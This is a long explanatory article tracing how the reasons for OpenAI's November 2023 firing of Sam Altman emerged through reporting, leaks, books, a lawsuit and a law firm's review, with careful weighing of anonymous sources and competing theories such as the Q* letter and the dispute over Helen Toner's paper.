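# How the reasons for Sam Altman's 2023 firing from OpenAI came to be reported, 2023 to 2026

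## The firing, the five days that followed and the people involved

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors gave one reason, that he had not been consistently candid with them, and published no evidence for it. Almost all the staff then threatened to leave, and late the following Tuesday the company announced that Altman was coming back. Reporters offered conflicting explanations from the first weekend on. Outsiders could not read in any detail what had worried the directors until about two and a half years later, after several rounds of leaks, two books, a lawsuit and a long magazine investigation.

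OpenAI was one of the most valuable start-ups in the world, and the people who fired Altman were not its investors. They could fire him because of how OpenAI's founders had set up the company.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as people at most intellectual work) to be built safely and for everyone's benefit. The research needed far more computing power than they had planned for. OpenAI (2019) explained that its leaders knew of no existing legal form that would let them raise billions of dollars and still put the mission first. So they designed one, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit.

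Investors and employees could earn a return from this company up to a ceiling. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors kept control of the company. Everyone who bought in signed papers accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter, its published statement of purpose, came before their own returns, even if they lost some or all of their money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

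OpenAI's investors had very little say in how it spent their money, though people who supply capital on this scale normally get some, as Fortune (2023) noted three days after the firing. Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), but had no seat on the board. By then a planned sale of shares valued the business at about $86 billion. OpenAI has since replaced this arrangement with a foundation that controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its legal duties.

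Later accounts often mention the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft that was separate from the board of directors despite the confusingly similar name. Three weeks before the firing, OpenAI (2023) wrote that either company needed the panel's approval before deploying a model above a certain level of capability. The panel had no say over which models to train. GPT-4 was the first model to come before it.

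### The six directors, and the three who had left

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were not employees and held no equity in the company. The joining dates below come from *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which the commentator John Loeber pieced together from public filings and archived web pages the day after the firing.

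| Director | Main role in November 2023 | Joined the board | After Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 | Chief executive, no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chairman of the board | By the end of 2017 | President, no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | By the end of 2017 | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | April 2018 | Stayed on the board |
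| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | By the end of 2018 | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | September 2021 | Left the board |

Loeber doubted that "independent" fully described D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. D'Angelo was building Poe, a chatbot platform that partly relied on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of a research institute on AI governance. Loeber did not accuse any of them of acting on these ties.

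The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left by July, and nobody replaced them. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, announced in March that he was stepping down because of conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left the same month. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left after entering the presidential race (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd*, 2023).

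Hoffman's exit may have been less voluntary than it looked. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) reported that Altman had asked him to go and was adamant about it, citing "people familiar with the situation". Hoffman declined to comment and Altman did not respond. The sources were anonymous, meaning that the reporter knows who they are but has agreed not to publish their names. Much of the early reporting on the firing depends on such sources, and readers cannot tell from the phrase "familiar with the situation" whether a source witnessed the events or heard about them afterwards.

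Loeber found no stated reason for Zilis's departure. A reason emerged in May 2026, when she testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's suit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Musk is the father of her children, and in 2023 he was starting a rival company, xAI. Fortune (2026) quoted a text in which she told a friend that nothing could be done once he set up a competitor that would recruit from OpenAI.

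Lawyers had already questioned Zilis in a deposition, which is sworn questioning of a witness before a trial, recorded and transcribed. When Zilis testified at trial, a lawyer for OpenAI repeatedly used the transcript to point out where the lawyer thought Zilis's answers had changed, according to Local News Matters (2026). Lawyers may also play a recorded deposition to the jury, as Musk's side did with Toner's.

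The three departures shrank the board from nine directors to six, which lowered the majority from five votes to four. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The three independent directors could not have removed Altman by themselves, but with Sutskever they had the four votes they needed. On the old board, the same four people would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd.

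Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed, and Semafor's reporter thought Hoffman might have had the stature to stop it. Both views are plausible, but we can only guess how the three would have voted. Zilis sent Altman a kind text on the day of the firing, yet she told the court in 2026 that several incidents during her time on the board had made her concerned about his candour. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Altman himself had been trying to add directors in the months before November.

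### From Friday to Tuesday night

The board voted to remove Altman, and the directors told him on a video call on Friday 17 November, at about noon in California. They had given Microsoft almost no notice. The public announcement followed within the hour. It put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge as interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. (The journalist Keach Hagey would report in 2025 that Murati had herself supplied evidence to the board.)

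In the announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered them in doing their job, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They mentioned a "deliberative review process" but did not explain who had carried it out or what it had examined. They gave no example or date of a misleading statement, and did not indicate whether the problem concerned money, safety, personal conduct or something else. They also did not disclose how each of them had voted or who had first raised a complaint. The Associated Press (2023) asked the company that day what the lack of candour was about, but got no immediate answer.

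In the same announcement, Brockman lost his position as chairman of the board but was to keep his job at the company. He resigned within hours, writing to the staff, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, left the same day.

By Saturday evening OpenAI's executives were negotiating over Altman's possible return and the board's resignation, according to Semafor's sources. On Sunday 19 November Altman went back to the company's headquarters for more talks, which collapsed that night. The board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with a new chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Shear said he had thought about the offer for "just a few hours". He promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days. He also threatened to resign unless the board gave him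 evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

At almost the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary. The offer weakened the directors' position. They had legal control of OpenAI, but much of its value depended on what its about 770 employees knew, and those employees could now move to Microsoft together.

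On Monday 20 November, employees told the board in an open letter that they might leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported that they suggested new independent directors such as Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They also said that replacing Murati was against the company's interests, in a passage that InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reprinted.

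Counts of the signatories differ because people kept signing all day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* collected reports that about 500 had signed at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed by the end of Monday; The Irish Times carried the article. Another widely repeated count is 745, but the difference matters little because most outlets gave the size of the staff as "roughly" 770.

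Murati and Sutskever both signed the employees' letter, Sutskever three days after voting with the majority to fire Altman. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," Sutskever wrote in a post on X that the Sun Journal quoted, adding that he would do everything he could to reunite the company. That left D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as the only directors still willing to defend the firing. They held out into Tuesday, while some of OpenAI's investors explored legal action against them. Late on Monday Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, told staff in a memo that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning.

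The five days ended on the night of Tuesday 21 November, when OpenAI announced in a post that it had an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* reproduced the post. Some accounts date the return to Wednesday the 22nd because of time zones. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported the news at 1:51 on Wednesday morning on the American east coast, when it was still Tuesday evening in San Francisco.

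The new board had three members: Taylor as chairman, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep a seat. The agreement became official on 29 November, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. Toner (2023) announced her formal resignation within hours. Murati went back to being chief technology officer. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board.

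In messages to staff that day, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened. Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for their work on the settlement, wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will, and noted that OpenAI had not lost any employees. Neither he nor Taylor mentioned what the old board had accused Altman of being less than candid about.

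## What reporters could and could not establish in the first five days

Reporters spent the five days trying to find out what the directors meant by "not consistently candid". They put forward six explanations: a split over safety, a quarrel over how fast to sell products, Altman's outside ventures, two directors' ties to the effective altruism movement, a dispute about a research paper, and a letter about a supposed breakthrough called Q*. The first five concern things that existed or happened, and only the letter is in serious doubt. But reporters mostly lacked evidence that any of the six was the reason four directors voted to fire Altman.

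### Safety and commercial speed

The Information, a technology news site, reported that the firing followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Its sources were people with knowledge of the situation and a transcript of a staff meeting where Sutskever took questions after the firing. At least two employees asked him whether this was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Some employees took the question to imply that Sutskever thought Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly. Although the transcript is good evidence of what people said at the meeting, it is weak evidence of why the directors acted, because these employees were guessing at Sutskever's views from someone else's question.

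*OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, thezvi's compilation from 20 November, quotes Sutskever rejecting the word "coup" and describing the firing as the board doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Casey Newton wrote the same day in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that some employees took this to mean that OpenAI had been speeding up the technology too much.

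A person with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Altman and the board had clashed over how fast to develop AI, how to commercialise products and what steps were needed to reduce harm. Kevin Roose of The New York Times had heard from several current and former employees that Altman and Brockman could be too aggressive about starting new products. The technology journalist Kara Swisher heard much the same from her sources. *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) brought these reports together on the Saturday. It described the strain between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its commercial success as one leading early theory, and connected it to a wider argument between "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly, and "doomers", who fear it could destroy humanity. It added that the exact cause was still unclear.

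The strain was real, and later reporting has not contradicted it, but by Sunday night there was evidence that it was not the reason for the firing. Shear, the new chief executive, posted that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job and that it had nothing to do with any specific disagreement on safety. He added that he would not have accepted without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the directors fired Altman for selling too much too soon.

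In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had. If so, safety was one of the subjects on which they thought he had misled them. This is different from a disagreement about how cautious to be, and Shear's denial does not cover it. Readers could not make this distinction in November 2023, because nobody had published an example of a misleading statement on any subject.

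### Outside ventures and effective altruism

Bloomberg reported over the weekend that Altman had been seeking billions of dollars in the Middle East for a new chip company. The project, code-named Tigris, was meant to rival Nvidia, according to a summary in the essayist Gwern's bibliography on Altman. Altman was also courting the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank about an AI device to be developed with Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer. Sutskever and his allies reportedly objected that these projects took advantage of OpenAI's name.

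Newton saw an obvious conflict if the head of a nonprofit meant to promote cautious AI development was also building a for-profit chip company that might speed it up. Platformer then raised what turned out to be a better question, namely what Altman had told the board about his ventures and when. Their existence alone could not answer it. Many founders run several companies, and if the board had known about a side project and disliked it, that would have been a policy disagreement. The ventures would fit the directors' stated reason for firing Altman only if he had kept things from them. The New York Times reported in December that the board thought he had not been forthcoming about Tigris, though it remained unclear whether the complaint concerned the whole project or only details such as the investors.

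Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and some of them were early funders of research into the long-term dangers of AI. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the movement. Its reputation had collapsed a year earlier along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known supporters. The Wall Street Journal gave the movement a large part in the affair and, in a headline, blamed "a fervent belief" for fuelling the blow-up. It also reported that OpenAI's leaders and staff had been worried about the press portraying them as "a bunch of effective altruists" and had discussed the problem two days before the firing.

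Removing Altman took four directors, and only two of them had these ties. The theory therefore doesn't explain why D'Angelo and Sutskever voted to remove him, and Toner and McCauley may have shared whatever reason they had. A director's beliefs about AI risk could affect how seriously that director takes a chief executive's evasions, but they don't show whether there were any. The theory still did damage. By Monday, thezvi recorded, people in venture capital and technology circles were predicting online that the affair would discredit all concern about AI safety.

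### The quarrel over Toner's paper

On Tuesday 21 November reporters obtained an email that Altman had written to colleagues before the firing, about a paper Toner had co-written for her centre at Georgetown. According to the New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023), Altman thought the paper criticised OpenAI's safety efforts and praised those of its rival Anthropic. One passage contrasted Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off elsewhere.

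Altman wrote that he had reprimanded Toner, and that the paper was dangerous to the company while OpenAI was under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he told his colleagues. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how hard it is for the public to judge the intentions of countries and companies that build AI. A person involved in the conversations told the newspaper that senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether to remove her from the board. Shortly afterwards, Sutskever sided with the directors who wanted to remove Altman.

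The same article reported that the remaining directors had vetted four candidates for one of the empty seats and could not agree on any of them, according to two people familiar with their deliberations. If Toner had left while those seats were empty, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have been three of five directors, and by voting together could have outvoted D'Angelo and McCauley. Altman may have cared about the paper for exactly the reasons he gave in his email, but control of the board was also at stake in the fight over Toner's seat.

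The programmer Simon Willison wrote the next day that this was the first reporting he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation" (Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*). Most of that reporting has held up. Three weeks later, the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried a further report, *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), in which one person said that Toner had emailed the other directors about the paper after Altman raised his concerns, and had offered to answer questions.

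The first reports did not include the allegation that made the quarrel matter to the other directors. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had started lying to them to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). In December 2023, a person familiar with Altman's perspective had already told The New Yorker that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board. Both sides therefore accept that Altman wanted Toner off the board but disagree about whether he was honest in trying to remove her.

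Without that allegation, the story reads as a personal feud. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* summarised it under the label "Tables turned", as if Toner had simply removed Altman before he could remove her. The New York Times also reported that Sutskever thought Altman was not always honest with the board, but it gave no example and did not connect his doubts to the attempt to remove Toner.

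### The Q* letter

The most dramatic explanation for the firing came on Wednesday 22 November, after Altman had secured his return. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said several researchers had written to warn the board that a discovery could threaten humanity. The discovery involved Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a project whose model could solve certain mathematical problems. The model performed only at the level of a schoolchild, but some at OpenAI thought it might be a step towards AGI.

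The reporters said they had not seen the letter, could not verify what the model could do, and had received no response from the people who wrote the letter. Their sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances that included selling new advances before understanding the consequences. One source said OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. A spokesperson replied that the message, from Murati, only alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy.

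A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. 9to5Mac pointed out that this was only one person's word against a plausible story. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Karen Hao of The Atlantic that researchers' concerns had not caused the board's decision. In Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, Newton reported that the board had received neither a letter about Q* nor the letter Musk had publicised on X, which accused Altman and Brockman of deceit. By the end of the month, two people familiar with the board's thinking had also told The Messenger that the board never received the Q* letter, and that it was not clear anyone had ever written it (AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023)).

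These anonymous sources may overlap, so we cannot count them as independent witnesses. The denials are still more believable than the original report, for two reasons. People close to the directors were well placed to know whether a letter reached the board. And people who spoke for the directors' side gave up a useful defence by denying it, since nearly everyone was attacking the directors for having no good reason to fire Altman, and a letter warning of a threat to humanity would have helped their case.

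The project itself was real. The Information reported that it had worried some staff, and two people familiar with it confirmed to Hao that OpenAI had applied it to mathematics, though they doubted it was such an alarming breakthrough. The false story about the board could have grown out of the true one about nervous researchers, but nobody has shown that it did.

### What the board and the company said

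Readers could weigh these explanations against three statements from inside OpenAI. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) has the full text of a memo that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent to staff on Saturday. Lightcap said "definitively" that the board had not acted because of malfeasance or anything related to the company's financial, business, safety, or security and privacy practices. He called the matter a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

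Lightcap was not a director, so his memo is second-hand evidence of the board's reasons, based on what executives had gathered from several conversations with the directors. Two days later he was among the first to sign the employees' letter, whose signatories complained that the board had never provided written evidence despite many requests. By that account, he had seen nothing in writing about the board's reasons when he firmly ruled some out in the memo.

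The four directors sent the staff a memo on Sunday night. All of them signed it, including Sutskever, who said publicly the next morning that he regretted his part in the firing. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), a syndicated New York Times report, quotes the main charge, that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined the directors' ability to supervise the company. The directors said Altman had lost their trust, but again cited no specific incident.

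Shear's post about safety came the same night and was also second-hand. He did not say what the "completely different" reasoning was. People familiar with the situation said that he, too, had been unable to get the board's detailed reasons in writing, though his post suggests he had heard a spoken explanation.

Newton wrote in Platformer that the cumulative effect of these statements was "to all but exonerate Altman", who now seemed to be losing his job over "unspecified miscommunications". But Lightcap and Shear were addressing whether the firing was about money, safety or security. The directors' complaint was about truthfulness, and a chief executive can mislead a board about any of those subjects even when the board has no objection to how the company handles them. Lightcap also softened the charge by describing a breakdown in communication, which can be the fault of both sides, whereas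 the directors blamed Altman's behaviour.

Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) noted that companies usually send off departing executives with faint praise or a euphemism. OpenAI's directors had all but called Altman dishonest in their first announcement, so many observers assumed there was a more serious reason for firing him. When Lightcap denied this and nobody gave a lesser reason, the directors looked either secretive or foolish.

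Employees were given two explanations for the firing and were "unconvinced and furious", according to the headline of an article by a reporter named Hays, listed in Gwern's bibliography. Whatever the explanations were, the employees' letter showed that they had not persuaded people who knew the company well.

### Who was talking to reporters

Altman and his supporters spoke early, often and under their own names. Brockman posted a timeline of the firing on X on Friday night, and the Associated Press used it at once (O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). The timeline gave a first-hand account of how Brockman learned of his own removal, but contained nothing about the board's reasons. The investor Ron Conway called the firing "shocking" and "irresponsible". When Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team, many employees, including Murati,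 replied with hearts.

People inside the company also spoke to reporters anonymously. Three people who were on a video call between executives and directors, hours after the firing, described it to The New York Times. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the board was endangering the company's future. Toner answered that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. The employees' letter repeated Toner's remark without the accusation from Kwon that had prompted it, and the remark became one of the most damaging things anyone held against the board that week.

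Newton noticed at the time that Altman had coordinated his posts with allies at the company. The private side of the effort came out only in April 2026, when The New Yorker reported that Altman had gone to his house in San Francisco and put together a group to plan his return. The group included lawyers, former staff, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Lehane encouraged Altman to be active on social media, and Chesky sent negative information about the board to the journalist Kara Swisher.

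The magazine reported that Altman also told Murati, then the interim chief executive, that his team was doing "opposition research", or looking for damaging information, on her and on the people responsible for his removal. Altman has said that he does not remember telling her this. He has not needed to deny the rest of the effort, because much of it was public and it is not unusual for an ousted chief executive to hire advisers and ask friends to speak up for him.

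A journalist can receive such material and still report independently. Swisher reported that week, from her own sources, that a key tension lay between Altman and Toner, and she described Altman as "aggressive, sometimes imperious and yes, self-serving". The campaign probably mattered less for any particular claim that reached print than for making some subjects easier to report on than others. Reporters could find people to tell them how the talks were going or how angry the staff were, but those who knew what Altman had done were mostly unwilling to speak.

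Toner declined to comment when Newton emailed her. thezvi noted that by Monday the board had said nothing in public apart from the announcement and Sutskever's remarks to staff. Reporters did find "people familiar with the board's deliberations" who gave the directors' side, but these people described moods and quarrels and supplied no documents or dates to support the charge of dishonesty. Newton wrote that the directors' silence made Altman the hero of the story. Their reasons for holding back came out only later.

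### A correct explanation that nobody could weigh

At least one journalist learned the directors' main reason within about two and a half days of the firing. *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* appeared before the news that Altman was going to Microsoft. Its author had heard from sources that some directors found Altman dishonest and unreliable, and felt they could not oversee the company because they could not believe what he told them. Six months later, Toner said publicly, in nearly the same words, that all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Her statement confirmed the journalist's account of what the directors thought, though it did not show whether they were right about Altman.

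The first coverage included the reason for the firing, but readers had no good way to pick it out. One report said that directors could not believe Altman, and another said that a letter had warned them of a danger to humanity. Both relied on unnamed people whose claims nobody could check. A careful reader who counted sources might even have preferred the Reuters report about the letter, which specified two. The true report also sounded duller, and because it gave no example of why directors distrusted Altman, it added little to the board's announcement that he was "not consistently candid".

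Very few people gave specific, first-hand accounts under their own names that week. Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 before its release, came close. He said he had found that the board did not know how easily people could get round the model's safeguards and had not tried the model. But Labenz had no part in the vote and could only ask, in the title of his account, whether he had got Altman fired.

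Errors were only part of the problem with the early coverage. The report of the Q* letter was probably a mistake, and the stories about ideology claimed more than their evidence could support. Most of the rest was accurate about the tensions inside OpenAI and, in places, about the directors' main complaint. The gaps were not the reporters' fault either. Keach Hagey and Karen Hao, who shared bylines on reconstructions of that week in The Wall Street Journal and The Atlantic respectively, later wrote the two books that filled in much of what was missing.

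Semafor reported that, a week after Altman's return, the best explanation was still the one in the board's first announcement. A person familiar with the matter told its reporter that Altman's lack of candour had made it impossible for the directors to uphold OpenAI's mission. The missing details were making some employees uneasy, and some had begun asking about jobs at rival companies even after it was clear that Altman would be back.

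## Leaks, a law firm's review and a director's interview, December 2023 to May 2024

The missing details began to appear within a fortnight of Altman's return. By mid-December 2023, five news organisations had published parts of the directors' case, in far more detail than anyone had given during the week of the firing. At the end of May 2024, Toner gave most of the same account on the record. Hagey and Hao supplied much of the evidence in 2025, but the board's reasons had already been reported.

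### The December reports

The first details reported concerned an attempt to remove Toner from the board. In early December, Charles Duhigg gave Altman's side in a New Yorker article about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. On 6 December, TIME's profile of Altman, *CEO of the Year 2023* (Bajekal, 2023), set out the accusation against him. It reported that he had told one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately, which two people familiar with the discussions said was untrue. Three days later, The New York Times identified McCauley as the director whose view Altman had allegedly misrepresented.

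This gave readers something they had lacked in November, a specific falsehood allegedly told to a director. TIME's sources said the episode had not triggered the firing but was typical of how Altman undermined the board's oversight. Two of them said he played people off against each other and tried to make information flow through him. One described him as "keeping the picture somewhat fragmented", so that directors struggled to learn where anyone else stood. Bajekal acknowledged that some of this is normal in business. The profile drew on more than 20 interviews. Many of the interviewees admired Altman, but four who had worked with him over the years called him slippery and at times deceptive.

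TIME also reported that senior OpenAI leaders had told the board they were worried about Altman's behaviour and its effect on the company's culture. These complaints help to explain why the staff revolt surprised the directors, who had expected the company's executives to react differently.

On 8 December Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post described those complaints. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Leaders Warned of Abusive Behavior before Sam Altman’s Firing* (2023) and Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* both excerpted the article. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told Tiku that a small number of senior leaders, including managers of large teams, had complained to directors that autumn. The leaders had said Altman was psychologically abusive, set employees against each other and caused chaos and delays. Several employees said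 they feared retaliation. One told the board that Altman had turned hostile after hearing criticism and had then undermined the employee's position on the team.

The two sources called these complaints a major factor in the firing. The complaints led the directors to review Altman's conduct, which is probably what they meant by the "deliberative review process" in their announcement. They weighed many employees' devotion to Altman against the risk of losing leaders who found him toxic.

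The directors did not use the word "abuse", which came from employees. The Post's sources were passing on what staff had told directors, so readers were at least two steps away from the conduct. The directors seem to have been struck by how closely the complaints matched their own dealings with Altman. Several already thought he had lied to them in the campaign against Toner. Bloomberg's sources, in the version The Star carried, described months of unease about Altman's manoeuvring and lack of openness. The executives probably confirmed a view the directors were already forming.

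Bloomberg reported on the same day that executives had approached directors warily because they feared what might happen if Altman found out. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the whole senior leadership team had asked for Altman's return, and called him a chief executive "open to different points of view" (BNN Bloomberg (2023)). The reply is good evidence of support for Altman in late November but weak evidence about what executives had told the board in October, because the same person could have complained about Altman and then asked for him back.

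The employees' letter has a similar weakness as a defence of Altman's conduct. The Post reported that people who identified themselves as OpenAI staff described intense peer pressure to sign it. TIME noted that employees had been about to sell shares at the $86 billion valuation, some of them for millions of dollars, and feared that the sale would collapse. The signatories therefore had reasons to sign that had nothing to do with whether Altman had been honest with the board, though this doesn't mean that they secretly wanted him gone.

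The New York Times's account of 9 December, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, focused on Sutskever. Two people with knowledge of the matter said that Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level in October, and that Sutskever then told several directors he might quit. The directors took this as an ultimatum to choose between Sutskever and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer said it was "categorically false" that Sutskever had threatened to leave.

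Later in December, The Wall Street Journal gave a more substantial explanation for Sutskever's turn against Altman than wounded pride, which readers could easily have inferred from the earlier account. According to the Journal's sources, Sutskever approached fellow directors in early October and recommended firing Altman, citing roughly 20 occasions when he believed Altman had misled OpenAI's executives. The promotion of Jakub Pachocki upset him because he saw it as an example of Altman's old habit of promising the same responsibilities or resources to two people at once. Altman has described his style as "dynamic" and has said that he sometimes gives people leadership roles temporarily before hiring someone else for the job.

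The figure of 20 implied that somebody had been keeping a record, which is stronger evidence than a bad feeling about a colleague. But the public did not see the examples. They also concerned Altman misleading executives, whereas the board had accused him of a lack of candour with the board itself. An executive who has seen the chief executive mislead colleagues has good reason to warn the directors, but the directors would still need to know whether he had misled them too.

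Most of the December reports relied on people close to the directors, some of whom may have talked to several reporters. The other side said less. OpenAI told TIME that it could not discuss the details until an independent review was complete, and Altman attributed the affair to "real misunderstandings" with members of the board. Ron Conway, one of the first people Altman called after the firing, dismissed the offences as "nitpicky" and nowhere near serious enough to fire anyone for, but he did not say that the directors had invented them.

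Toner gave an interview to The Wall Street Journal that month, and Robison (2023) reported in Fortune on her decision to speak out. Toner did not speak at length until May 2024.

### Murati's memo and her answer

On 7 March 2024 The New York Times reported that Murati was one of the executives who had criticised Altman to the board. Isaac (2024), one of the article's reporters, wrote on X that Murati had approached the directors with concerns about his leadership in the weeks before they fired him. Until then most people knew her as the interim chief executive who had tried to bring Altman back.

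According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), the newspaper's sources said Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had also shared her concerns with the board. She described how he would win colleagues' support for his decisions and then undermine people who challenged him or who, in his view, took too long to decide. Sutskever reportedly raised similar concerns. The directors feared that both might leave if Altman stayed, and that other talented people would follow.

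Murati answered the same evening in a note to staff. She wrote that she and Altman had a "strong and productive" relationship in which she gave him frank feedback, and that when the board asked her about him, she told the directors what she had already told Altman. She said she had never supported the firing and had fought it "aggressively". She blamed former directors for the story and accused them of trying to scapegoat her with "anonymous and misleading claims". Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) quoted those words when she left the company that September.

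In her note, Murati confirmed the newspaper's central fact, that she had given the board critical feedback about Altman before the firing. No other executive had confirmed doing so under their own name. The note still reads as a denial, and The Decoder changed its headline to fit. Murati disputed who had started the conversation and whether she had wanted the directors to act on it as they did. Those points matter to her reputation, because someone who brings a complaint to a board looks more like a party to the outcome than someone who answers its questions, but they make little difference to what the directors had heard.

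Sutskever's lawyer similarly denied that Sutskever had approached the board about Altman. In 2026, The New Yorker reported that Sutskever had compiled his evidence at the directors' request. If the directors went to him first, the denial could be literally true and still mislead readers about his role.

The New York Times article also described a concern about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had begun investing in young AI companies in late 2021. Altman legally owned the fund, as Axios had reported in February, and some directors thought his ownership let him escape the nonprofit's supervision. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and had been the quickest way to start the fund. By April, Altman no longer owned it.

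### The WilmerHale review

On 8 March, the day after the article about Murati, OpenAI announced the result of the independent review that it had promised when Altman returned. Altman had told staff in November that he expected Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to oversee it. But in an update published with Altman on 8 December, Taylor described a committee of only himself and Summers, which had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Leaving D'Angelo off the committee made sense because he had voted for the firing and was a witness to it.

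Taylor and Summers had played no part in the firing, but they had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and he had publicly thanked them for doing "an incredible amount" during the crisis. A damning result from the review might have forced them to reopen that agreement.

WilmerHale's lawyers worked for three months. According to the summary OpenAI published, they conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked at management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others they identified themselves. The summary does not name any of these issues.

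The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the firing, and that the announcement of 17 November accurately described the directors' decision and reasons. The directors believed that removing Altman would ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. The lawyers also found that the directors moved quickly, without warning the most important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Their best-known finding is that the board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

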